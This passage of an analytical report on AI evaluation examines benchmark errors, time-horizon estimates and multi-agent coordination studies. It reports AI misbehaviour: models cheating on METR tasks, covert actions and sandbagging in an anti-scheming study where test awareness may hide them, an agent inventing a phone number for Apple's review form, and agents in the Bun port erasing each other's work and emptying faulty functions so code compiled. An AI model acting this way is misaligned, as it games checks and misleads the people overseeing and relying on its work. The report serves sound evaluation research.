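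Which score is more useful depends on the decision. Comparing models on a leaderboard requires common conditions, although a common scaffold may still suit some models better than others. For a dangerous capability, the higher score is more relevant, because an attacker won't be limited to the Standard scaffold. A specialised scaffold may do part of the work itself, which matters for claims about the model's intelligence. But if the model and scaffold together can break into a power station, the danger is much the same however much the scaffold contributes.

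The scaffold doesn't always make this much difference. When METR (2026) moved to new evaluation software in January, it attributed most of the changes in its time horizons to new tasks and random variation between runs, and only a relatively small share to the software. But an evaluator who has tried only one scaffold can't tell whether it made a large or small difference.

Agents can also fail because of obstacles unrelated to the ability under test. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a CAPTCHA (a check that the user is human), a limit on the number of requests and a button that doesn't respond properly. A person could deal with each of these in a minute, but not across hundreds of automated tasks, so the benchmark wrongly records the failures as a lack of ability.

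### Faulty tasks and leaked answers

Benchmarks contain mistakes, and these often lower the scores of strong models most. When the grading of a hard task is faulty, a strong model may solve the task and get no credit, while a weak model would have failed it anyway.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, has errors that more test runs do not remove. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks, or 27.6% of the set, that models often failed to solve. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of these, or about 82 tasks, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI deliberately picked tasks that looked suspicious, so this percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but those 82 tasks are about 16% of the full set. If their tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect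 programmer would score no more than about 84%.

OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. This contamination raises scores. If a model has memorized the answers to a share *c* of the tasks and can solve a share *p* of the rest, it scores *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*. For example, a model that has memorized 20% of the answers and has a real success rate of 50% scores 60%.

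Faulty tests can reward contamination, so the two errors don't simply cancel out. A test that accepts only one way of writing a correct program can reject a valid solution from a model that has to find its own, while a model that has memorized the original solution may pass easily. A score well above 84% on SWE-bench Verified could therefore be a warning sign. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer usefully measured coding ability. OpenAI competes on the benchmark, so it isn't a neutral judge, but Epoch AI also rated SWE-bench Verified as "Flawed" in September.

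Epoch AI has also had to correct its own mathematics benchmark. The new version, released in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* in June 2026, addressed errors in 42% of all the problems and reduced the hardest tier from 50 problems to 43. If every error had caused the grader to reject the right answer, no model could have scored above 58% on the old version by answering correctly. The actual effect was probably smaller, since an error need not cause a right answer to be rejected, but it would have grown as models improved. GPT-6 Astra later scored 97.6% on the corrected tier, a result that would not have been visible on a benchmark with a large share of wrong answers.

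Contamination is harder to fix than a wrong answer, because a model can benefit without having seen the exact questions. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues point out that close paraphrases of test questions also end up in training data, and that some evaluation platforms are also used for training. Any task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough to train on. A model may then do well on tasks of that exact kind and less well on the real work they stand for, even if no one has leaked anything.

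### Three time horizons for one model

METR's three time horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differ only in how they treat runs in which the model cheated. The estimate is about 11.3 hours if METR counts those runs as failures, 71 hours if it leaves them out, and over 270 hours if it counts them as successes.

Suppose an agent attempts a task ten times. It solves the task honestly four times, fails honestly twice and cheats four times. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% (four out of six) if the runs with cheating are excluded, and 80% if cheating counts as success. A thousand more runs in the same proportions would give the same three rates.

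Each rule for scoring runs in which the agent cheated assumes something about what would have happened if it had been unable to cheat. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the agent would have failed every time, so the estimate is too low if it could sometimes have done the work. Counting cheating as success assumes that the agent would always have succeeded, which is almost certainly too generous. Leaving those runs out assumes that the agent cheats equally often on tasks it can and can't do. If it cheats more when it is stuck, the remaining runs overstate its ability.

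The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of at least 24, or about four and a half doublings. At METR's recent doubling time, that is about 20 months of AI progress. This spread helps explain why METR called none of the three estimates robust. METR had also already warned that its tasks were unreliable above 16 hours, and two of the estimates are far above that. The upper limit of the middle estimate, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

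Reviewers also have to find the cheating first, and any they miss counts as honest success under all three rules. METR reports in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that an AI system it used to review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 found many cases of cheating. Reviewing a model's reasoning works better than reviewing its answers alone, but only as long as the reasoning shows the cheating.

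### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises that it is being tested may behave differently. If it deliberately does badly, the test underestimates its capability. If it behaves better than usual, a test of its honesty or obedience gives too favourable a result.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research tried to reduce covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or intentionally underperforming in a test. They gave OpenAI's o3 model extra training in reasoning about written principles against such behaviour. In 26 evaluations, with more than 180 test environments that differed from those in training, the rate of covert actions was 13% for the original model and 0.4% for the model with extra training.

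Taken at face value, that is a reduction by a factor of more than 30. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test, and the researchers found evidence that awareness of being evaluated made covert actions rarer. They therefore couldn't rule out that recognizing the tests explained part of the improvement. Testing in more environments of the same kind would make the 0.4% estimate more precise, but it wouldn't show how the model behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it.

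The experiment studied how models choose to behave, and deliberate underperformance was among the behaviours it counted. It doesn't show that any capability score is too low, but evaluators can't assume that a model is trying its best. For GPT-5, the AI review of its reasoning helped METR judge that strategic underperformance was unlikely. METR also had OpenAI answer an "assurance checklist" about whether the measured capabilities and the monitoring could be misleading. The answers made METR more confident, but METR then had to rely partly on the word of the company whose model it was testing.

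### Errors in the human times

METR's scale has its own systematic error if the human times it is based on are wrong. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, uses the average time of successful human attempts as the length of a task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of METR's data, examines what happens if those times are uncertain.

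Random errors in the times for individual tasks widen the confidence intervals for the horizons by only 14%, because times that are too long for some tasks partly make up for times that are too short for others. But if all the times are off in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from each other, every horizon changes by a factor of 2.3, which is more than one doubling, or about five months of progress.

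The times may also be too short, because METR averages only the successful attempts, and people who gave up on a task or got it wrong might have needed longer than those who succeeded. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. But METR also used people who were new to each project, which makes the times longer.

The doubling time was much more stable, never moving by more than 10%. But ErnestScribbler notes that the trend could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, because those tasks would then look too short compared with the easy ones. METR hasn't published the data needed to check this. ErnestScribbler's analysis is a single blog post with code written mostly by AI, so the exact percentages may be unreliable.

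An error in METR's procedure could also go unnoticed because so much of the evidence comes from METR. Of the 71 substantive measurements in Costa's record, 52 come from one version of METR's time horizon project. Although 16 sources contributed to the record, he calculates that this concentration leaves it about as diverse as if it had 1.85 equally large sources. Because the 52 results share the same tasks and fitting method, they can agree closely and still all be wrong in the same way.

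### Success on the job

The largest systematic error may come from differences between test tasks and ordinary work. Witkin quotes METR's list of these differences. A program can score all of METR's tasks, which leaves less room for open-ended problems and value judgements. The tasks involve no other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few carry a severe penalty for a mistake. Each difference probably makes the tasks easier than real work of the same length, so a time horizon measured on them will tend to overstate the length of work one can delegate.

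OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates how often, in actual use, the company's agents completed research assignments from its staff without human help.

| Estimated human working time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If we fit METR's kind of curve to the October figures, taking about 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two ranges, it crosses 50% at about 2.2 hours. METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from June, was five times that. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that METR's new horizon for recent models is about a working week, but he relies on a report in The Information and doesn't state the success rate. If he is right, the difference for GPT-6 Astra may be nearer eighteenfold.

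Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* argues against the best-known AI forecasts on the grounds that agents handle much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest. Naam estimates that the tasks agents complete 80% of the time are 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after correcting for ambiguous or unsolvable assignments and faulty tools, and nine minutes long at Google, which released similar data. The corresponding figures in benchmark-based forecasts are 33 and 41 times as long. Naam acknowledges that exponential growth can close even a hundredfold gap in about seven doublings. His more important claim is that task length in real work is growing much more slowly than forecasters expected, so the gap is widening.

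However, the two sides of Naam's comparison don't measure the same thing. One difference is that the benchmark side is partly a projection. A gap of 33 times over 16 minutes implies an 80%-success horizon of almost nine hours, more than twice the longest that METR had measured. Naam derives this figure from the Epoch Capabilities Index, assuming that a five-point gain still doubles the horizon.

The human times also differ, because an estimate for a researcher's own assignment is presumably based on someone who already knows the project. If that person is ten times faster than METR's participants, the largest factor Naam allows for, the gaps shrink to about three and four times. If the person is three times faster, the gaps are still 11 and 14 times. Nobody knows the right factor for OpenAI's staff, so "33 times" is a poor measure of how wrong the benchmarks are.

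Success also means something different in the two cases. METR's agents work alone until a program scores the result. A researcher at OpenAI can step in at any time, and the agent then no longer counts as having worked without help. Some researchers may step in only because a hint is quicker than waiting, which would make the real-work figures too low. But TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that appears complete can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. If OpenAI's estimates miss some of those mistakes, the figures are too high.

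Using an 80% threshold makes the comparison especially sensitive to bad assignments. Suppose one assignment in ten is impossible. An agent then has to succeed on 89% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% of all assignments. With a slope like the one in OpenAI's October data, the impossible assignments make the 80% horizon almost three times shorter, but the 50% horizon only 1.4 times shorter. Naam tries to correct for this and says the uncertainty in the correction doesn't change his overall conclusions much.

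Naam's claim about growth also depends on the threshold. A curve through OpenAI's March figures crosses 50% at about 51 minutes, so the 50% horizon more than doubled by October. That is about one doubling every five months, which is not far from the benchmark trend. The 80% horizon hardly grew on the same curves, from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October. The 80% figures are less reliable because they lie outside the range of the data in the table. Naam also compares October with June, not March. Still, someone who looks only at the 80% horizon will conclude that progress in real work has nearly stalled, even though the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks has doubled.

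Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's further caveat that part of the doubling may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. Agents completed 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, 35% of those to launch one, and 25% of those to write code for inference, the software that runs a finished model. If half of the assignments were monitoring and half inference code, the overall rate would be 52%. If researchers learned from experience and raised monitoring to three quarters of the assignments, the rate would be about 66% with the same agent. Researchers could also give better agents harder work, which would hide some of the improvement.

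The categories in TechRadar show similar differences. Between August and October, agents succeeded in 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of research infrastructure tasks. A single real-work horizon averages over these categories, so a company with a different mix of work would get a different horizon from the same model.

Naam's evidence supports a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. Benchmark horizons overstate how long an assignment an OpenAI researcher can give an agent and expect to get back finished, and even a generous correction for expert speed doesn't quite remove the difference. The agents could still be useful. Infobae reports that in an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. The researchers were judging their employer's product, but they would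 also know how often the agents fail.

### Work that requires judgement

In its November 2026 update, METR tried to add some of the difficulty missing from the tests. Besides asking models to design new evaluations, METR had them score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. The results suggest that progress on tasks a program can check doesn't carry over fully to work that needs judgement. One explanation is that companies train models by rewarding correct answers, which is much harder when nobody can quickly tell which answers are correct.

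Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluation designs useful, but also that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true if the bar was lower than real usefulness. In that case, counting useful designs would have missed substantial progress, because the count was zero both times.

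Human grading avoids the bias towards tasks that programs can check, but it introduces other biases. Graders may have their own ideas about what makes a good evaluation or a good argument, and a second group of graders might apply a different standard. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on human-graded tasks to remain difficult to establish.

Benchmark horizons can also understate what agents can do in some kinds of work. Cotra describes agents that wrote a browser or a C compiler (a program that translates C code into instructions for a computer), projects that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than the agents' measured horizons would have suggested. All of these projects had very precise specifications. An agent can apparently get far on a huge project if it can keep checking its own work, but fail at a much shorter one if nobody has told it exactly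 what to do.

The errors therefore don't all point the same way:

| Source of error | Usual effect on the result |
|---|---|
| Weak scaffold, small budget or technical obstacle | Capability looks too low |
| Tests that reject correct answers | Score too low, especially for strong models |
| Test material in the training data | Score too high |
| Cheating that counts as success | Score too high |
| Cheating that counts as failure | Score too low if the agent could have done the work |
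| Model recognises the test | Capability too low if it holds back; behaviour looks too good if it is on its guard |
| Timing people who are new to the project | Time horizon too long |
| Leaving out failed human attempts | Time horizon too short |
| Tasks cleaner than real work | Too optimistic about most real work |

Evaluators can't assume that these errors cancel out, because their sizes vary from model to model and several grow as models get better.

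### Long real tasks that people examine closely

One way to find such errors is to give an agent a real job and study the full record of its work instead of reducing it to a score. Kapoor and colleagues call this an open-world evaluation. It typically consists of one or a few tasks that would each take a person days or weeks. The agent usually works in a real setting, with live websites and users, and people may help it past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested.

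In the first experiment, an agent had to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Many benchmarks test whether agents can write code, but this task also required signing the app, publishing a privacy policy, filling in Apple's forms and passing the review. The agent succeeded, but it needed one avoidable intervention because it had forgotten where it had stored some login details.

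The experiment cost about $1,000, of which only $25 was spent on developing the app. Nearly all the rest was spent on having the agent repeatedly check whether Apple had finished its review. Without being asked, the agent changed its approach to use fewer tokens. It also invented a telephone number for the review form. A benchmark that recorded only whether the app appeared in the store would have missed both. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about the results four weeks before publishing them, because such an agent could soon submit apps in large numbers.

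They say such experiments aim to find the upper bound of what agents can achieve, meaning their best performance under good conditions. But a success sets only a lower bound and is very weak evidence of reliability. One success in one attempt rules out only success rates below 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

The same method can expose weaknesses that benchmarks miss. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment with two unpublished AI papers. Their authors wrote down the main research questions, and agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model usage to answer them. The human authors then reviewed the agents' papers and clearly rejected both. Since the human papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't have learned the answers in training or found them online, which rules out the most obvious form of contamination.

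Two failures in two attempts are weak evidence by themselves. By the rule for a row of failures, the success rate on such projects could still be as high as 78%. The researchers learned much more from the over one hundred hours they spent on the agents' records. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within a day, often after trying them on poor or artificial data. Their AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems that human reviewers later found, but the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. Both agents finished with time left and more than half of their model budget unspent, so a larger budget would probably not have helped.

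This kind of close study has its own systematic errors. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach after months of work on the same question. In other open-world evaluations, the people who ran the experiment are often the only ones who have described it. They can make the agent look more independent than it was if they choose when to help it and don't record every intervention.

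The main drawback of open-world evaluations is that a second group can't easily recreate the same situation. These evaluations also involve so few runs that two attempts by one agent may differ more than attempts by two different agents. Both problems make them unsuitable for ranking models or measuring a trend. Judging the results takes experts in the field, and even careful readers may overlook something important because the records can run to hundreds of millions of tokens. Kapoor and colleagues want such evaluations to complement benchmarks, and recommend that evaluators release the records so that others can search them for what the first readers missed.

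The internet also changes between attempts. An agent that repeats the App Store task in a year may find detailed instructions online, perhaps even the published account of the first attempt. If it then succeeds faster or more cheaply, that would not prove that agents have become more capable.

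## What groups of agents can do that one agent cannot

Even a perfect measurement of one agent would not establish what ten agents can do together. In a multi-agent system, several agents exchange messages or act in a shared environment. They may divide up a job, check each other's work or argue until they agree on an answer. The system shows emergence if it has a property that separate tests of its members do not predict. Before calling a group's success emergent, an evaluator therefore has to work out what the same agents would achieve without interacting, which is often a lot.

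### Ten attempts without teamwork

Suppose an agent solves a task 20% of the time. Ten copies that work independently all fail with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so at least one succeeds 89% of the time. In general, if each of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A team of ten agents that solved the task 85% of the time would look far more capable than any of its members, but it would have done slightly worse than ten agents working independently.

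A team shows emergence only if it beats this baseline with the same number of tokens. If communicating doubles the tokens each agent uses, ten communicating agents should be compared with twenty independent ones, and there is a 99% chance that at least one of the twenty succeeds. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) distinguishes adding parallel attempts from adding new roles, and suggests comparing designs that differ by a single agent. With independent attempts, agent number *n* adds *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ to the success rate. In the example, that is 16 percentage points for the second agent and less than three for the tenth. Replacing the tenth agent with a coordinator that uses the same number of tokens would therefore raise the success rate if the coordinator added more than about three points.

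The baseline holds only if there is a way to recognise a correct answer. A program can check a proof in Lean, and good tests can often check computer code. If nobody can tell which answer is correct, picking one of the ten at random brings the success rate back to 20%. A vote helps only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one. On a yes-or-no question, a majority of three agents is right 65% of the time if each agent is right 60% of the time, but only 35% of the time if each is right 40% of the time.

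Differences between tasks also lower the baseline. GPT-5 always solved about a third of METR's tasks near its time horizon and never solved another third. If it solves the rest half the time, its average success rate is 50%, and the formula predicts 99.9% after ten attempts. But the third it never solves would stay unsolved, so the real figure would be about 67%. An evaluator should therefore calculate the baseline for each task from repeated solo runs. A team's success on tasks that its members failed dozens of times alone is much better evidence of emergence than a high average.

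### Ten steps that all have to work

A group can also be less reliable than its members. If ten agents each do one step of a job, each step succeeds 95% of the time and a single mistake ruins the result, the whole job succeeds only 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Each agent would still do well if tested alone. Multiplying the agents' success rates predicts the group's result, so this isn't emergence either.

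A reviewer can stop errors from carrying over into later steps. If a reviewer catches and corrects 80% of the mistakes after each step, the error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and the job succeeds about 90% of the time. But if each review costs as much as a step, the same money would pay for two attempts at the whole job, at least one of which would succeed 84% of the time. The reviewer has to catch about two thirds of the mistakes to beat a second attempt. This is harder if the reviewer runs on the same model as the agent that made the mistake, since the two may well overlook the same things. A second attempt, though, helps little if nobody can tell which result is correct.

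### Which tasks gain from coordination

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks (eight models on two of them), with the same prompts and tools throughout. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and the system joins their answers. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns subtasks and checks the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debate over several rounds. A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its agents can also message each other directly.

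The table gives the average success rate of one agent and the relative change for two kinds of team.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | One agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial research | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on the web | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| WorkBench | Office work with 16 tools | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
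| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| PlanCraft | Making objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |

Decentralised teams did best on web research, with a gain of 9%, and on office work, with a gain of 6%. Across all benchmarks and kinds of team, the average change was −0.3%.

The agents' transcripts suggest why the results for finance and Minecraft differed so much. When a team researches a merger, one agent can read regulatory news, another can read the company's filings and a third can study the effects on operations. The orchestrator then combines their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent makes a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, putting the stone in place and crafting the wall. The team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory, which every agent could already see,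 to another, and only the third agent did anything necessary. Messages between the agents used up the budget.

The best-supported general pattern in the study is that adding agents helps little or does harm once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. Part of this is unavoidable, because a high score leaves less room for improvement. The rule also has exceptions. Finance Agent and Terminal-Bench had almost the same starting score, yet using an orchestrator raised the score on Finance Agent by 81% and lowered it on Terminal-Bench by 19%. Debate helped with office work even though a single agent already solved 63% of it. Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that identifies the best arrangement for 87% of configurations not used to fit it, but those came from the same six benchmarks. The model is much worse at predicting success rates on a new kind of task.

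Some of the smaller differences may be noise. The SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench results are based on only 20 tasks per configuration, so each has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

Even the large gain in finance doesn't establish emergence, because the experiment compares a team with one agent rather than with several agents and a good way of choosing between their answers. The centralised teams solved 63% of the tasks. If every task were equally hard, two solo attempts would solve 58% and three would solve 72%, provided somebody picked out the right answers. The study's independent teams don't test this, because they join all their answers together without voting or choosing the best. Recognising a good financial analysis may be difficult, so the orchestrator could well be doing something valuable.

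It is also unclear whether teams and single agents had equal budgets. Kim and colleagues state that every system had the same budget of reasoning tokens, averaging 4,800 per trial. But they also report that single agents achieved five times as many successes per 1,000 tokens as hybrid teams, although the two had similar success rates (46.6% and 45.2%). With equal token use, their successes per 1,000 tokens should have been almost the same. If the teams used more tokens, that may explain some of their gain in finance, and it makes their losses in Minecraft look even worse.

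### How errors spread through a team

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. These figures are estimates, based on the tokens in the transcripts, of the extra work that coordination failures cause, not ratios of failure rates. On average, single agents failed 53.4% of tasks and independent teams failed 63.0%, a ratio of about 1.2. Strangely, independent teams come out worst on the amplification measure, even though their agents never exchange messages and the study records no coordination failures for them. That measure also didn't significantly predict success once the analysis controlled for other measures of coordination, so it deserves little weight.

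The study's breakdown by type of error is more useful. Single agents forgot or left out relevant information at a rate of 16% to 25%. The rate was 8% in centralised teams, 11% in decentralised teams and 24% in independent teams, where agents don't check each other's work. Self-contradictions also became rarer with an orchestrator. But communication adds a new type of error, in which agents misread a message or work from different versions of the facts. These errors occurred at a rate of 1.8% with an orchestrator, 3.2% with debate and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which had the most complicated rules for who talks to whom.

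Communication also grows faster than the team. Kim and colleagues fitted a formula to their data in which *n* agents take a total of 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724 turns, so doubling the team roughly triples the turns. By this formula, ten agents would need about 157 turns for work that takes one agent seven. If the budget stays fixed, each turn gets only a small share of it. In tests with up to nine agents, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did best in teams of seven, and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in smaller teams. Mixing strong and weak models did not solve the problem. Mixed teams with an orchestrator scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams of only the strong model, while mixed teams that debated scored two points higher.

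*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a similar pattern in building web applications. The number of tokens used per agent fell as agents were added, reached its lowest point at about eight agents, and then rose because of coordination costs. Eight is not necessarily the best team size, because total token use kept rising with more agents and the team with the lowest use per agent may not produce the best result.

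### Whether skill at working alone carries over

Evaluators could learn a good deal about teams from solo tests if agents that are good at working alone were equally good at working with others. In *Single-Agent Scaling Fails Multi-Agent Intelligence*, Hu, Yan and colleagues (2025) looked for this connection in 41 open-weight models that Alibaba and Meta released between 2023 and 2025. They compared the models' scores in mathematics, programming and science with their scores on questions about what somebody believes or feels, and on 198 questions about how to act in games that require coordination.

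For Alibaba's Qwen models with about eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the average score on ordinary tasks rose from 23% in the first generation to 64% in the third. The score on understanding others rose only from 44% to 55%. Ordinary tasks improved more even after allowing for the different starting points, since the odds of a correct answer rose about sixfold on them and only 1.6-fold on the questions about others. On the coordination games, models of this size stayed between 20% and 35% across most generations. With 198 questions, each of these scores has a margin of error of about six points, so a small improvement could have been missed.

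The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Each model answered written questions on its own, so the tests involved no interaction between agents. A model might answer questions about coordination games correctly but fail to coordinate with a partner, or coordinate well despite answering poorly. Developers also train models heavily on mathematics and programming, so the gap may reflect that focus more than the difficulty of cooperation. The study included none of the strongest closed models. Still, it gives evaluators a reason not to assume that a model with better solo scores will work better in a team.

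### Information that no single agent holds

Another approach is to look for signs of coordination in the agents' behaviour, whether or not it makes them more successful. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) uses a guessing game. In the main experiment, ten agents each name a number from 0 to 50, and the sum has to match a hidden target. The agents can't see each other's guesses and don't know how many others are playing. After each round, they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low.

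Suppose the target is 206. If all ten agents search in the same way, they might all guess 25, for a sum of 250, then 12, for a sum of 120, and gradually close in on 20 and 21. The group then alternates forever between sums of 200 and 210, because ten identical guesses always add up to a multiple of ten. The group can win if six agents guess 21 and four guess 20, so the agents have to settle into different roles without discussing them.

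To detect this, Riedl looks for synergy, which is information that several agents hold jointly but none holds alone. Toss two coins and ask whether they match. Either coin by itself tells you nothing about the answer, but the two together settle it. The information that two agents' current guesses give about their next guesses has four parts:

total information = unique to A + unique to B + redundant + synergy

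Information is redundant if either agent would provide it, as when both always make the same guess. A second test applies to the whole group:

*S* = *I*(*V*ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − Σ *I*(*X*ₖ,ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁)

*V* is the difference between the group's sum and the target, *X*ₖ is agent *k*'s guess, and *I* measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If *S* is positive, the group's current error provides more information about its next error than the total from each guess taken separately. The test can miss synergy in groups with a lot of redundancy, because it subtracts information the guesses share several times.

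Short games can appear to show synergy by chance. Riedl therefore compared each game with shuffled versions of itself. Swapping guesses between agents within a round destroys any stable roles, and rearranging blocks of rounds breaks up longer patterns of mutual adjustment. Games with real coordination should show more synergy than their shuffled versions.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 played 600 games, 200 with each of three prompts. The first gave only the rules and a search strategy, the second also gave each agent a personality, and the third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. In the test on pairs, about 32% of groups had significantly more synergy than their shuffled versions, compared with the 5% expected by chance. In the whole-group test, only 3.5% did, which is below the chance rate, although the combined evidence from all groups was highly significant. If the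 whole-group effect is real, it is too weak to show up reliably in a single game.

Telling the agents to think about others made their roles more distinct. It also made it easier to predict the group's next error from the guesses of any three agents, which was hardly possible under the other two prompts. But the third agent's guesses added almost nothing to the prediction from the most informative pair. Success rates didn't differ significantly between the prompts, so the instruction apparently changed how the groups coordinated without making them detectably better at the game.

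The results also depend on the method of analysis. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three categories instead of two and used a stricter comparison with agents that don't coordinate, only the groups told to think about others passed the test on pairs. All the results come from one game, and apart from the whole-group test, the measures of synergy cover only two or three agents at a time.

A group can show synergy in this game without being more capable than one agent, and Riedl doesn't claim that the groups beat a solo agent. A single agent that controlled the whole sum could find any target from 0 to 500 in at most nine guesses by halving the range each time. The game is hard only because it divides control among agents that can't talk, and in preliminary tests each additional member lowered the odds of success by about 8%. But the game did reveal a failure that a solo test of number guessing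 probably would not. Agents using the reasoning model Qwen3 could get stuck in endless loops of thought while trying to reconcile their own search with the group's feedback.

### Sixty-four agents and one engineer

Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes a practical job far larger than any of these experiments. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript, which Sumner originally wrote in the programming language Zig. He wanted to move it to Rust, whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. The old code had 535,496 lines, and Sumner estimated that a small team of engineers would need a full year to rewrite it. In May 2026, using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, he did it in 11 days. (Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun.)

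He ran about 50 agent workflows. Typically, one agent did a piece of the work, two others reviewed it, and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, without the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case, a reviewer noticed that the new code would free a piece of memory while another part of the program still needed it, and then free it a second time. The code had compiled without errors. At the busiest stage, 16 of these loops ran at once, with 64 agents in total.

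About two minutes into the first full attempt, the agents started running version-control commands that hid or erased each other's unfinished work. Sumner banned the commands and later divided the agents among four copies of the code. When he asked for code that compiled, some agents replaced the faulty functions with empty ones, so he changed the reviewers' instructions to stop this.

According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, writing the new code took about two days, and none of it compiled at that point. The agents then worked through about 16,000 compiler errors, by Sumner's count. Two days after the first run of Bun's full test suite, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23, and the tests eventually passed on all six platforms. In July, Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside Claude Code,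 a good sign that the new version was already in everyday use.

The port sets a lower bound on what a supervised group of agents can achieve. It doesn't show how much of the success came from interaction, because nobody gave the same job to one agent. The old code had 1,448 files averaging about 370 lines each, so the agents could translate much of it in parallel. Sixty-four agents working for 11 days do at most 704 days of work, so one agent might have needed up to two years at the same pace, but it might still have finished. Finishing in 11 days is valuable, and speed could matter a great deal for some dangerous uses, but working faster is different from being able to do something that one agent could never do.

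The reviewers are the most likely source of a real gain from interaction. But a single agent could also have reviewed its own code after clearing its memory of writing it, and Sumner doesn't report trying this. He also spent about three hours working out translation rules with the model before it wrote any code, monitored the agents for most of the 11 days, and changed the workflows when they went wrong. The agents could recognise correct work because they had the old program as an exact specification and a test suite with a million checks. Independent attempts also do well when agents can recognise correct work.

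A smaller experiment could separate these contributions. Researchers could take a hundred of the files and give four set-ups the same model, translation rules, tests and total number of tokens. The first would be one agent working alone, the second a group working in parallel without reviewers, the third a group with separate reviewers, and the fourth a group in which each agent reviews its own work after its memory is cleared. If the group with separate reviewers passed the most tests, interaction between agents would be the likely cause.

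## Behaviour that appears only when agents interact

A group of agents can cause harm even when it has no abilities beyond those of its individual members. For example, two agents that set prices for competing shops can overcharge customers without any new skill, just by responding to each other in a certain way. Testing either agent alone in a market would not reveal that response.

Interaction changes agents' behaviour in several ways, often at once. Agents copy one another, so a trick or a mistake can spread. They respond to one another's actions, as when one seller's price cut leads another to cut too. They divide up work, so an agent may see only a harmless-looking part of a harmful job. They also change one another's environment, for example by leaving files that other agents read.

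Copying alone can make a group very sensitive to small differences between individuals. Suppose each agent that learns a trick passes it on to *r* others on average. If *r* is 0.9, a trick that starts with one agent reaches about ten agents on average before it dies out, because 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If *r* is 1.1, it can keep spreading until there are no agents left to reach. An evaluator who tested the agents one at a time would hardly notice the difference between the two cases.

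### How groups settle on a convention

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied how agents copy and respond to each other in a naming game. Each group had 24 agents running on the same language model. At each step, the program picked two agents at random, and each chose a letter from a list of ten. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points, and otherwise both lost 50. Each agent could see the results of its own last five games. The scoring gave agents a reason to agree with their partner, but the prompt didn't mention a larger group, so they had no reason to seek agreement among all 24.

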